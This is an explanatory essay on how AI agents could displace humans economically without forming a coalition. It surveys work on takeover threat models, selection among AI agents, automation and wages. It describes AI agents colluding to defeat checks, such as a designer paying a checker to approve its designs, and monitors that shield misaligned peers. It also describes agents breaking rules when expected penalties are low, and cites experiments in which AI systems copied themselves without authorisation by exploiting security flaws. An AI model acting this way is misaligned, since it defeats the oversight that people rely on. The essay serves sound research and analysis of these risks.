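# Human disempowerment through competition among AI agents without any coalition

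## How humans could lose ground to AI agents that never join forces

Human disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to decide its own future. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have often pictured it as a takeover, in which one very capable system, or several acting together, seizes control. It could also happen through uncoordinated displacement, in which many AI agents each pursue their own advantage, with no agreement among them, and their combined share of the world's income, resources and decision-making power grows while the human share shrinks.

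An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks or goals over many steps with little direct human instruction. It may work for a company or run one. Humans could lose ground to agents that form a coalition or to agents that only compete with each other. The distinction matters because much hope about AI rests on the idea that such agents would never unite.

### The fear of a coalition, and the hope that differing goals prevent one

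A coalition is a group of agents that agree, openly or tacitly, to act together and share the gains. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences (systems far more able than any human) that all want different things. He thinks the natural equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Their agreements would depend on reading one another's code, which humans cannot reason about reliably.

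In his example, people set two AIs against each other. One designs microscopic machines and has a secret goal of filling the world with staples. The other checks the designs, and its secret goal is to make paperclips. The designer does not need to know the checker's goal. It can commit itself to share half of everything it gains with any checker that approves the designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, the check no longer protects people.

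Some safety strategies rely on the hope that AIs with different goals will work against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post whose title states the opposite conclusion, describes the reasoning: AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably have goals that conflict with each other's, so people could arrange matters so that each AI gains by betraying the rest and cooperating with humans. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to a similar idea in *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that predicts a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post also raises the worry that AIs could deal fairly with one another and still act as an unchecked government over humans.

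Hendrycks (2023) thinks in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that many AIs with different goals may well be safer than one dominant system, but that the result would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that groups can use their skill at cooperating to exclude outsiders, though they expect broad gains in that skill to do more good than harm.

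How likely AI agents are to form a coalition is disputed, and there are decent reasons to doubt that they will. Rival owners don't want their agents to conspire with a competitor's. Much of what would let agents trust one another, such as readable code or promises that others can verify, would also help owners inspect them. But humans could lose ground even if no coalition ever forms.

### Carlsmith's chimpanzees

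Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes a unipolar world, in which one agent dominates everything, from a multipolar world, in which many agents are powerful but none dominates the rest. He thinks the danger extends beyond the unipolar case, because what matters is whether humans have been left out. Discussions of AI risk have sometimes assumed that the danger lies in the unipolar case. He compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered relative to humans even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

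The comparison with chimpanzees is useful because humans are far from being a coalition. Farmers, timber companies and governments compete with each other, and governments sometimes go to war, yet chimpanzees still don't control their forests. Carlsmith adds that an AI system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, through selling valuable goods and services, and that the behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused.

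He also calls the wider argument from chimpanzees suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate, so intelligence alone does not determine who controls whom. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. And humans would enter competition with AI agents holding nearly all the property and all the votes, while chimpanzees never owned the forest or shares in human firms. The comparison therefore shows that the weak can be powerless even when the strong compete with each other, but it leaves open whether humans will end up as the weak party.

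Carlsmith's own subject is AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of that kind by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later, without a separate figure for the uncoordinated cases. Uncoordinated displacement may need less than he assumes. An agent told to cut costs or secure a supply of electricity can displace people while doing exactly what its owner asked. A summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud puts the problem this way: even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you, ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves what humans want.)

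### The reply in four premises

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that large-scale failure does not always require deliberate coordination, but asks anyone who alleges such a failure to specify what starts it, how it spreads, and which barriers would have to fail. An account this specific of how uncoordinated AI agents could displace humans needs four premises.

1. Each AI agent or AI-run firm gains by replacing humans or outbidding them.
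2. These separate gains add up to a fall in the human share.
3. Rivalry among the agents does not reverse the sum.
4. Human ownership, law and votes do not make up for it.

Premise 1 looks the safest, but it holds only if the agents want the same things people want, such as land, energy or paying customers. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. He grants that the end of cooperation would leave humans no worse off if the AI could get what it wants without taking anything they have. But he expects any agent whose goals have no natural stopping point to want the same resources as people, because having more nearly always helps.

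Premise 2 is a claim about addition, which Manheim (2018) illustrates with a small model in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Several agents push on the same system without coordinating. The system behaves well until the total push passes a threshold, *a*, beyond which further pushing does damage. Each agent's push is smaller than *a*, but the sum is larger. For example, if the threshold is 10 and twelve agents each contribute 1, the total exceeds the threshold by 2.

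The model only partly fits human displacement. Manheim's agents damage their own goals when they cross the line, so they have a motive to learn restraint, but an agent that displaces a person may bear none of the loss. However, the model also leaves out how gains can offset losses in an economy. For example, a worker whom one firm replaces may find a better job at another. The main question about this premise is whether there are enough such offsets.

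The obvious objection to premise 3 is that rivals often bid against each other for help. Ten agents competing for human workers and customers would drive wages up and prices down. Mohseni agrees that competition among AIs for human partners raises what humans receive. In his model, though, competition can't raise it above the value of what humans contribute, which falls to nothing once AI can do without them. The extreme case is what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a production web, in which automated firms supply one another and need nothing from outside.

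Premise 4 is probably the most contestable. Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that if humans own and operate all the AIs, the profits go to humans, so nobody is disempowered in terms of income. Carlsmith sees an encouraging precedent in drug companies, which race to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market have raised minimum standards. Mohseni is less hopeful about law in the long run. He accepts that laws would protect humans if they still applied after humans had lost their leverage, but someone has to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, their protection depends on whether that AI cares about humans.

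### Human share and human level

The human share is the fraction of income, resources or decision-making power that humans hold, and the human level is the absolute amount. The two can move in opposite directions, but people often conflate them when arguing about AI and prosperity.

Suppose humans hold 90 units of wealth, which grow by 2% a year. Ten rival AI agents hold 1 unit each, and their holdings grow by 20% a year. Nobody steals anything and no agent cooperates with another.

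| Year | Humans | Each agent | Ten agents together | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 6 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 38 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 237 | 2,374 | 6% |

Over 20 years, the human level rises by about half, but the human share falls from 90% to 26%. Humans lose their majority between years 13 and 14. The world remains multipolar throughout, with each agent holding only about 7% of the total even in year 20, much less than humans hold together.

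The growth rates are invented, and 20% a year for decades would be extraordinary. The example also assumes that the main rival to premise 4 is false, because it treats the agents' wealth as their own. If people owned all ten agents, the human share would be 100% in every row. But the arithmetic does show that a lasting gap in growth rates is enough to shrink the human share. The ratio of the agents' wealth to human wealth rises by about 18% every year, whether the agents like or hate each other.

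Mohseni's formula for human welfare illustrates the optimistic case, in which people's share of resources falls without making them worse off. It measures welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where *x* is the share of resources in human hands and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans have everything (*x* = 1) and productivity is 1. They are equally well off afterwards if *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive for the people who use them, a quarter of the resources is enough, and a share of 26% leaves humans slightly better off.

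Humans with a smaller share of the wealth can still have more of the things that technology can multiply. But Mohseni points out that humans need land, food and energy, and that technology reduces the amounts they need only up to a point. Suppose nobody can increase the supply of a good, and everyone rents it at the market price and spends the same fraction of their wealth on it. In year 20 of the example, humans would be 50% richer than at the start, but their share of the good would have fallen from 90% to 26%, and because the supply can't grow, they would have less of it.

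### Harm through prices and harm outside the market

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not included in its price. Suppose an AI-run firm gains 3 units a month by running a generator whose fumes cost the neighbours 4 units in illness and cleaning. The firm keeps running it because it doesn't pay the neighbours' costs, even though the overall result is a loss of 1 unit a month. Economists consider this a market failure, and the standard remedies (a tax, a legal limit or a right to sue) make the firm take those costs into account.

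A pecuniary externality is an effect on outsiders that works only through market prices. Suppose a tenant pays 10 a month for a plot that is worth 12 to her. An AI-run firm to which the plot is worth 20 offers 15, and she has to leave. She loses her surplus of 2, but the landlord and the firm each gain 5, so the total rises by 8. A tax that kept the firm away would prevent her loss of 2 but also the gains of 10. In a well-functioning competitive market, economists regard such effects as part of how prices move resources to whoever can do the most with them. They usually see the tenant's loss as a matter of distribution, to be remedied, if at all, by giving her money rather than by blocking the rental.

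That reasoning is correct about the total gain but doesn't establish who receives it. If the landlord is human, humans as a group gain 3 from the sale. If the landlord is another AI-run firm, humans lose 2 and the agents gain 10. The trade is equally efficient in both cases. The usual reassurance about pecuniary externalities is that one person's higher rent is another person's income, but this requires a person to receive the rent or own the firm that collects it.

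The standard result also assumes complete markets. When people cannot borrow or insure against price changes, being outbid can reduce total welfare as well as redistribute it. For example, a family may lose its home in a price spike because it cannot borrow against future income.

Mohseni reaches a similar point from bargaining theory. He compares how each party would fare if the two had never met with how each would fare if they met and failed to agree. A bargain guarantees only that each party does at least as well as it would without an agreement after meeting. If AI can outbid humans for land, energy and materials, failing to agree can leave humans worse off than never having met AI, even without a war. An agreement may then be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides while leaving humans worse off than if AI had never existed. Most of his results treat all AIs as one party, so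 they do not by themselves show that ten rivals would have the same effect, though rival AIs could outbid humans without any agreement among themselves.

### What disempowerment adds to being relatively poorer

People can be rich and govern themselves while producing a tiny fraction of the world's output, as Luxembourg's people do. A fall in humans' share of output is therefore at most a warning of disempowerment.

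*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines disempowerment as humans losing their current autonomy and dominance in relation to other beings and the environment. Dominance is relative, so it erodes almost automatically as the human share of power falls, but humans could keep their autonomy if the stronger parties respected borders, contracts and votes, as Luxembourg's neighbours now do. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes disempowerment as a loss of causal influence over decisions and infrastructure, and observes that every actor can lose this influence at once, as nations do in an arms race that none of them wanted.

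A shrinking human share of the economy would lead to a loss of control only if influence depends on wealth or usefulness. Whoever has the most to spend can fund campaigns and lawsuits, and governments that need fewer human workers and soldiers may listen to people less, an idea researchers discuss as gradual disempowerment. Neither link is automatic, so evidence that AI agents are getting richer does not by itself show that people have lost influence.

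Disempowerment in the strong sense is also permanent, whereas people who are merely poorer than their neighbours can vote for a different tax system next year. In the worked example, humans hold nine times as much as the agents in year 0 and could easily outspend them. By year 30 the agents hold more than fourteen times as much as humans, who can no longer use any remedy that depends on outspending the agents.

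Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI agents, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. When AI agents displace humans without coordinating, people face small decisions, such as whether to automate an office or sell a field, and someone could sensibly agree to each one without ever agreeing to their combined effect.

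## Selection among AI agents for keeping resources

AI agents will differ in how many resources they leave to people. One company's agent may keep human staff on, while a rival's agent replaces them and spends the savings on more computers. If the second company grows faster and others copy its agent, agents of that kind become common, even if most agents originally left more to people and no two of them made an agreement. Selection, in which variants that replicate, earn or survive better spread at the expense of others, could turn a few agents that keep resources from humans into a population of them.

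### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection needs variation (members of a population differ), retention (copies resemble the original) and differential fitness (the differences affect how many copies each member leaves). It doesn't need genes or living things. Suppose 99 of 100 agents belong to a type that doubles in number every year, and the other belongs to a type that triples. The ratio of the second type to the first grows by 50% each year, so the second type is in the majority after 12 years.

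Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets these conditions. Companies use different models and give them different goals and constraints, which creates variation. Companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, so successful traits carry over. Some designs also survive and spread better than others. He adds that the number of generations matters, rather than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, but a new version of a program can be produced in minutes, so millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

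He contrasts this with an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival version. The laboratory's intentions then shape nearly all AI agents. The story also shows that a multipolar world, which some people hope will keep AIs in check, provides the variation that selection needs.

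### Selfishness without malice

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it pursues its own interests with little regard for humans. Such an AI doesn't need to hate anyone or even have feelings. A tree that grows tall and shades its neighbours is selfish in this sense.

His main example concerns the limits companies place on their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught only when the fines are smaller than the profits. The second agent has all the options the first has, plus some others. Suppose breaking a rule would earn 10, with a 20% chance of a fine of 30. The expected fine is 6, so the second agent breaks the rule and gains 4 on average. If the fine were 60, the expected fine would be 12, and the second agent would obey the rule as the first does. On average, the agent with more options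 never does worse, provided that it judges the odds correctly.

But this assumes that other people treat the two agents alike. Customers may prefer an agent that they know will never cheat, just as lenders prefer borrowers with a good record. The extra options are then a disadvantage. So the argument is strongest where outsiders cannot tell which agents are scrupulous.

This process can produce selfish agents even if no developer wants them. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written successful advertisements for a year from detailed human instructions. The company finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign, and later gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. He counts these choices as selection because they determine which agents spread. Building an altruistic agent doesn't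 solve the problem if other developers build less altruistic agents that outcompete it.

Hendrycks presents his scenarios as speculative, and he accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as it has among ants. The weak point in his argument is the inference that competition will make AI agents selfish towards humans in particular. Competition among restaurants mostly produces better food, because customers can taste it. Whether competition among AI developers works the same way depends on what their customers can observe.

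### A market in which machines make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine this selection with a standard economic model. Profit-maximising firms use machines and electricity to produce new machines and consumer goods. Each machine is hardware controlled by AI software. The firm decides how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it, but the software decides how to divide the machine's output between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, including its software, then turns any remaining output into consumer goods. Production uses up machines, so each one must make exactly one copy (*h* = 1) to keep their number constant.

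In a simple example, *H* million machines with *E* units of electricity produce 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) units of output. (This formula is only an illustration; the model covers a broad class of such formulas.) The electricity supply is fixed at 1 unit. With one million machines, output is 2 units. One unit replaces the machines and the other goes to people, which is the most they can get with any number of machines. With three million machines, output is 3 units, but replacing the machines uses all of it, leaving none for people.

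Now suppose an error in copying the software creates a few mutants, machines with *h* = 1.1. Firms can't tell the mutants from ordinary machines, so they give every machine the same amount of electricity. Each mutant makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods, while an ordinary machine makes 1 of each. If one machine in a thousand is a mutant at the start and firms keep dividing the electricity equally, the mutants outnumber the ordinary machines after 73 rounds. By then, human consumption has fallen by nearly half. New mutants that make even more copies of themselves can then displace these.

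A firm has no reason to object if its mutant machine makes extra copies of itself instead of goods. If a new machine sells for as much as a unit of goods, the firm earns the same either way. People lose out later, when machines that make fewer goods have spread.

The outcome depends on how well buyers can see what a machine will do. If they can read its software perfectly, the market can solve the problem by pricing machines according to their type. In the example, suppose mutants sell for nothing. A firm that gave one its full supply of electricity would pay 1 for the electricity and earn only 0.9 from goods, so it prefers to unplug the mutant. Ely and Szentes prove that when buyers can read the software perfectly, some equilibria (sets of prices and choices at which supply meets demand) are stable, meaning that a small number of mutants can't take over. Not all of them are stable, because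 mutants still spread if all machines sell for the same price even though buyers can see the difference.

If buyers can't observe the software at all, there are two kinds of equilibrium: an unstable kind in which people consume as much as the economy can sustain, and a stable kind in which machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

The most striking result is about the cases in between. Suppose buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, with an error of at most *a* in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + *a* could have come from an ordinary machine. To be as hard on the mutants as possible, Ely and Szentes calculate what happens if every copy with a higher reading is lost. A mutant's growth factor is then at least

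*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) is the probability that the reading stays within the normal range. This equals 1 for an ordinary machine and rises above 1 for a machine that copies itself very slightly more. The extra copies grow in proportion to the deviation, while the risk of detection at first grows more slowly. So some mutant can always invade the efficient economy, however small *a* is, and the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing.

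### How much the machine economy proves

The proof shows that some mutant can spread, but it may spread extremely slowly. Suppose the noise has a triangular distribution, with small errors common and large ones rare, and let *a* = 0.1. A mutant that makes 5% too many copies loses 12.5% of them to detection and dies out. One that makes 1% too many loses only 0.5% and grows by about 0.5% a round. Starting from one machine in a thousand, it needs about 1,400 rounds to outnumber the ordinary machines. If monitoring is ten times as precise, the fastest-growing mutant gains only about 0.005% a round and needs around 138,000 rounds. That may not take long if each round lasts only as long as copying a program, but it would take many thousands of years if each round lasts as long as building and wearing out a generation of computers.

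The result also depends on the shape of the noise. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If instead every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant that makes 1% too many copies would lose 5% of them and die out. The proof also requires that mutations can be arbitrarily small, but even the smallest real change to a program may have an effect large enough for buyers to notice.

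Other assumptions make the outcome this extreme. Because the electricity supply can't grow, extra machines reduce the output of every machine until each one produces only enough to replace itself. Because nobody can rewrite the software, people can't start again with clean machines. In the equilibrium without consumption, electricity is free, so anyone who could build a machine and prove that it made goods for people would earn a fortune.

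Ely and Szentes also assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both the machines and the electricity doubles output. This lets them treat each machine as a separate firm. But if large firms were more productive than small ones, a few firms might run most of the machines and keep the copies for their own use. They would then bear the loss when their machines made too few goods, and could compare the records of thousands of identical machines to find small deviations. This might protect consumers, but the model doesn't cover this case.

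Ely and Szentes mention only briefly that humans own all the firms and all the electricity, but I find this detail the most relevant to uncoordinated displacement.

 

People end up with nothing to consume because the electricity they own has a price of zero, even though the machines don't compete with them for property. Owning the machines doesn't protect people here because the owners can't see what their machines are doing. This weakens the hope that humans will be safe as long as they own the AIs, though better inspection would reduce the problem.

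### When keeping resources pays

Mohseni models selection more directly. Aligned AI variants leave a share *x*ₐ of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps.

An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − *x*ₐ of its resources, while a misaligned variant keeps 1 − *σq* on average. Misaligned variants spread if and only if *σq* < *x*ₐ, that is, if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of generosity. If *z* is the misaligned fraction of the population, it changes at the rate

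*z*(1 − *z*)(*x*ₐ − *σq*).

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources (*x*ₐ = 0.1) and a misaligned variant loses half of its resources when caught (*σ* = 0.5). Monitors must then catch more than 20% of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading.

This becomes harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so the probability of detection falls from its initial value *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). The table shows the expected penalty for two values of *q*₀. Misaligned variants spread wherever the expected penalty is below 0.1.

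| Misaligned fraction | Expected penalty if *q*₀ = 0.4 | Expected penalty if *q*₀ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| 40% | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| 60% | 0.080 | 0.030 |

With *q*₀ = 0.4, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of all variants and take over if they make up more than half. An accident that briefly raised the misaligned fraction from 40% to 60% could therefore have permanent effects.

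With *q*₀ = 0.15, misaligned variants spread from the start, without needing to cooperate with one another. Starting from 1% of the population, they take about 137 units of the model's time to reach half of it, but only about 53 more to reach 99%, because honest monitors become scarcer as the misaligned variants spread. The share of resources that AIs leave to humans falls from 9.9% to 5% and then to 0.1%.

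Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. The probability of detection then stays at 40% in the first example, and misaligned variants decline however common they are. But he expects detection to get harder as AI becomes more capable. He simulates a thousandfold rise in capability, measuring progress through it from 0 to 1. If the mix of variants stays fixed, the average human becomes worse off than before AI at 0.75. With slow, medium and fast selection, this happens at 0.68, 0.49 and 0.29. He chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures show the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

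The assumption that variants grow in proportion to what they keep may be wrong, because people also decide which AI systems to copy. A company might choose an agent because customers like it, even if it gives away some of its income. Mohseni's definition of a sanction includes any loss that a misaligned variant suffers, such as when developers retire it or customers leave it. It is then an empirical question whether all these losses together exceed what a misaligned variant gains by keeping what others give away.

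### Care for humans as a public good

Mohseni gives a reason to doubt that a few very generous AIs would be enough to look after humanity. If several AIs care about human welfare, a gift from any one of them benefits all the others that care, just as one resident's payment for a street lamp benefits the whole street. Each AI would rather that another one gave. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has.

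AIs that give resources to humans grow more slowly than those that don't. Suppose two AIs each own 50 units and earn 10% a year. One keeps everything, and the other gives half of its earnings to humans. After 50 years, the first owns about 5,870 units and the second about 573. Gifts to humans have fallen from 25% of the two AIs' combined income to about 4%.

In this example, humans receive more than ten times as much as at the start, because the economy has grown so much. In Mohseni's model, AIs divide the same total output in every period, so a smaller human share is also a smaller amount. He proves that if even one AI with some resources cares about humans less than a certain threshold, the human share eventually falls to the level at which humans are only as well off as they were before AI, or lower. The threshold is higher when AIs can achieve more with extra resources. But if all AIs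 care equally, there is an equilibrium in which each gives the same fraction and the human share doesn't fall.

The result depends on generosity being voluntary. Human societies pay for street lamps through taxes, so that people who wouldn't contribute by choice don't get richer than those who would. A tax on every AI would have the same effect if someone could enforce it.

### Is AI development more like breeding?

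The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the main objection to this argument in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that it resembles domestication, because developers can plan ahead and choose the traits they want, which may include obedience and docility. The more closely developers direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and even intense market competition need not favour selfish AIs.

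Breeders don't let dogs that attack people reproduce, so selection has made most dogs friendly to humans. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

In Mohseni's terms, domestication means a high expected penalty for misaligned variants, and he mentions developers' guidance as one kind of sanction. So the two sides mostly disagree about how large the penalty will be and how long it will last. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

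But domestication produces what the breeder wants, which isn't always good for everyone else. The Human Progress article notes that people have bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals. A company might likewise want an agent that obeys its managers perfectly while evading taxes or driving competitors' workers out of their jobs, and the company would consider that agent fully domesticated. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that AIs will turn on their owners, but much less reason to doubt uncoordinated displacement, which agents may cause by doing just what their owners ask.

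Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. Unlike animals, such systems could pass on what they learned and improve themselves by design instead of relying on chance mutations. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that humans should keep absolute and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

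Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many of their examples belong to the breeder category. Developers already use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but humans define the tests and decide which versions to keep. In a separate commentary in the same journal, he argues that their paper overstates how close we are to a dangerous form of evolution.

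*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. Dog breeders can miss rare failures too, but a dog can't do much damage before someone notices.

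The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. The experiments show that an AI system can escape a breeder's control over copying, but the ecosystem scenario also requires the copies to survive, obtain computing power and pass on differences that affect their success.

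### Evidence that would favour each side

Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't make much use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model and the whole system around it for their capacity to evolve.

To test whether Mohseni's condition holds, auditors could give agents opportunities to break rules, count how often the normal safeguards catch them, and track how much business the offenders lose. If safeguards catch one offender in five and an offender loses 30% of its resources, the expected penalty is 6%. Agents that leave more than 6% of their resources to humans would then be at a disadvantage. If the domestication view is right, the penalty will stay above the share of resources that well-behaved agents give up as AI improves.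 Hendrycks's argument would look stronger if detection rates fell with each new generation of models, or if companies kept buying agents they knew to be dishonest.

It would also help to know who decides which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich's case is strong as long as developers can retire a model and be confident no copies are still running. It would weaken if investigators found unauthorised copies that paid for their own computing, or if AIs took over the design and testing of their successors with little human review. Evidence on whether buyers can detect small deviations before they spread through later generations would help assess Ely and Szentes's model.

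Some evidence fits both views. A fast rise in spending on computers could mean that self-promoting systems are diverting resources from people, or that investors expect to sell more goods later, as they do when they build factories. AI agents' obedience to their owners in tests also does little to settle the question. Boudry and Friederich would expect it, but so would someone who thinks competing companies will use obedient agents to take resources from everyone else.

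## Jobs and wages when every employer automates separately

Each employer can cut its own costs by replacing staff with AI, so workers can lose their jobs even if every AI agent is obedient and none is more selfish than the rest. Suppose ten firms keep accounts for small businesses. Each charges $100 for a set of accounts that costs $90 to produce, including $60 in wages. An AI system could do the staff's work for $20 a set, which would cut the total cost to $50.

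The first firm to buy the system can charge $85 and earn $35 on each set of accounts. Its rivals would lose $5 a set if they matched that price with human staff, so they must automate too or lose their customers. Once all ten have automated, competition pushes the price towards $50 and most of the savings go to customers. A firm could keep its bookkeepers only if enough customers would pay extra for human work.

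None of these firms decides what bookkeepers earn. Each takes the going wage as given, because dismissing 20 people barely changes a market of a million. But if 10,000 firms each dismiss 20 people, 200,000 bookkeepers have to compete for the jobs that remain, and wages fall even at firms that never automated. This is a pecuniary externality, and no single firm has a reason to take it into account. (Laid-off workers also spend less, which costs other firms customers.)

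Automation can also create work. Suppose the AI did only part of the job, so that each set of accounts took a person four hours instead of ten. If the lower price tripled sales, the firms would need 20% more human hours. It is harder to see how automation would create work for people if the AI could do the whole job, and every other job too.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

The standard argument in economics is that employers would still hire people even if AI could do everything better, because people would have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost, the value of what it gives up by doing the task, is lower than that of other producers.

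In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished with clarifications two years later, the economics blogger Noah Smith uses the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because time he spent typing would be time away from making deals.

Smith accepts that AI may one day outperform people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. AI runs on computing power, or compute, which is finite at any moment. In his example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which is less than $200.

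This explains why people would still have useful work, but not how well it would pay. Suppose an hour on a large computer (a compute-hour) can either earn $100 in research or do bookkeeping that would take a person five hours. To use the computer for bookkeeping, an employer has to pay the $100 it would earn in research, or $20 for each hour of human work replaced. A human bookkeeper can therefore earn up to $20 an hour, above which the employer would use the computer.

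Suppose companies build so many computers that they run out of the most valuable research, and an extra compute-hour earns only $10. The bookkeeper's wage ceiling falls to $2 an hour. She is as skilled as before and still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but she may not be able to live on that wage. Better software has the same effect. If a compute-hour replaced 50 hours of bookkeeping instead of five, the ceiling would be $2 even if the compute-hour still earned $100.

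The wage can be well below the ceiling if many people want the same jobs. The owners of the computers don't need to cooperate to lower the ceiling. A cartel that restricted supply to keep the price of compute at $100 would also keep the bookkeeper's ceiling at $20, but competition among the owners lowers that ceiling to $2.

### Will compute stay valuable?

Critics often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more, and the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else rises without limit. He also expects very rich people to readily pay $300 for a haircut.

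But total spending on compute can rise while the value of each compute-hour falls. If companies buy 1 million compute-hours at $100 each, they spend $100 million. If they later buy 100 million at $10 each, they spend $1 billion. Spending has grown tenfold, but the bookkeeper's ceiling has fallen from $20 to $2. Smith's conclusion requires valuable new uses for compute to appear at least as fast as new computers. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his post, objects more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable.

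Smith makes an important exception for energy, because people need it too, whereas only AI needs compute. If companies can turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or even food. He compares this to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but needed urban land for their stables and people's time for their care. After motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were worth more in other uses.

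He doubts that energy will be the only limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the post, he called AI's use of land and energy the real economic danger and supported some legal limit on data centres. His case for well-paid work may therefore depend on a restriction that competing companies have no reason to impose on themselves.

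### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. At any time, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Firms hire workers and rent machines at market prices.

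The table applies their formula to an economy with nine units of capital (machines) per worker. The wage is 1 when machines can't do any tasks.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

(The example sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 and productivity at 1.)

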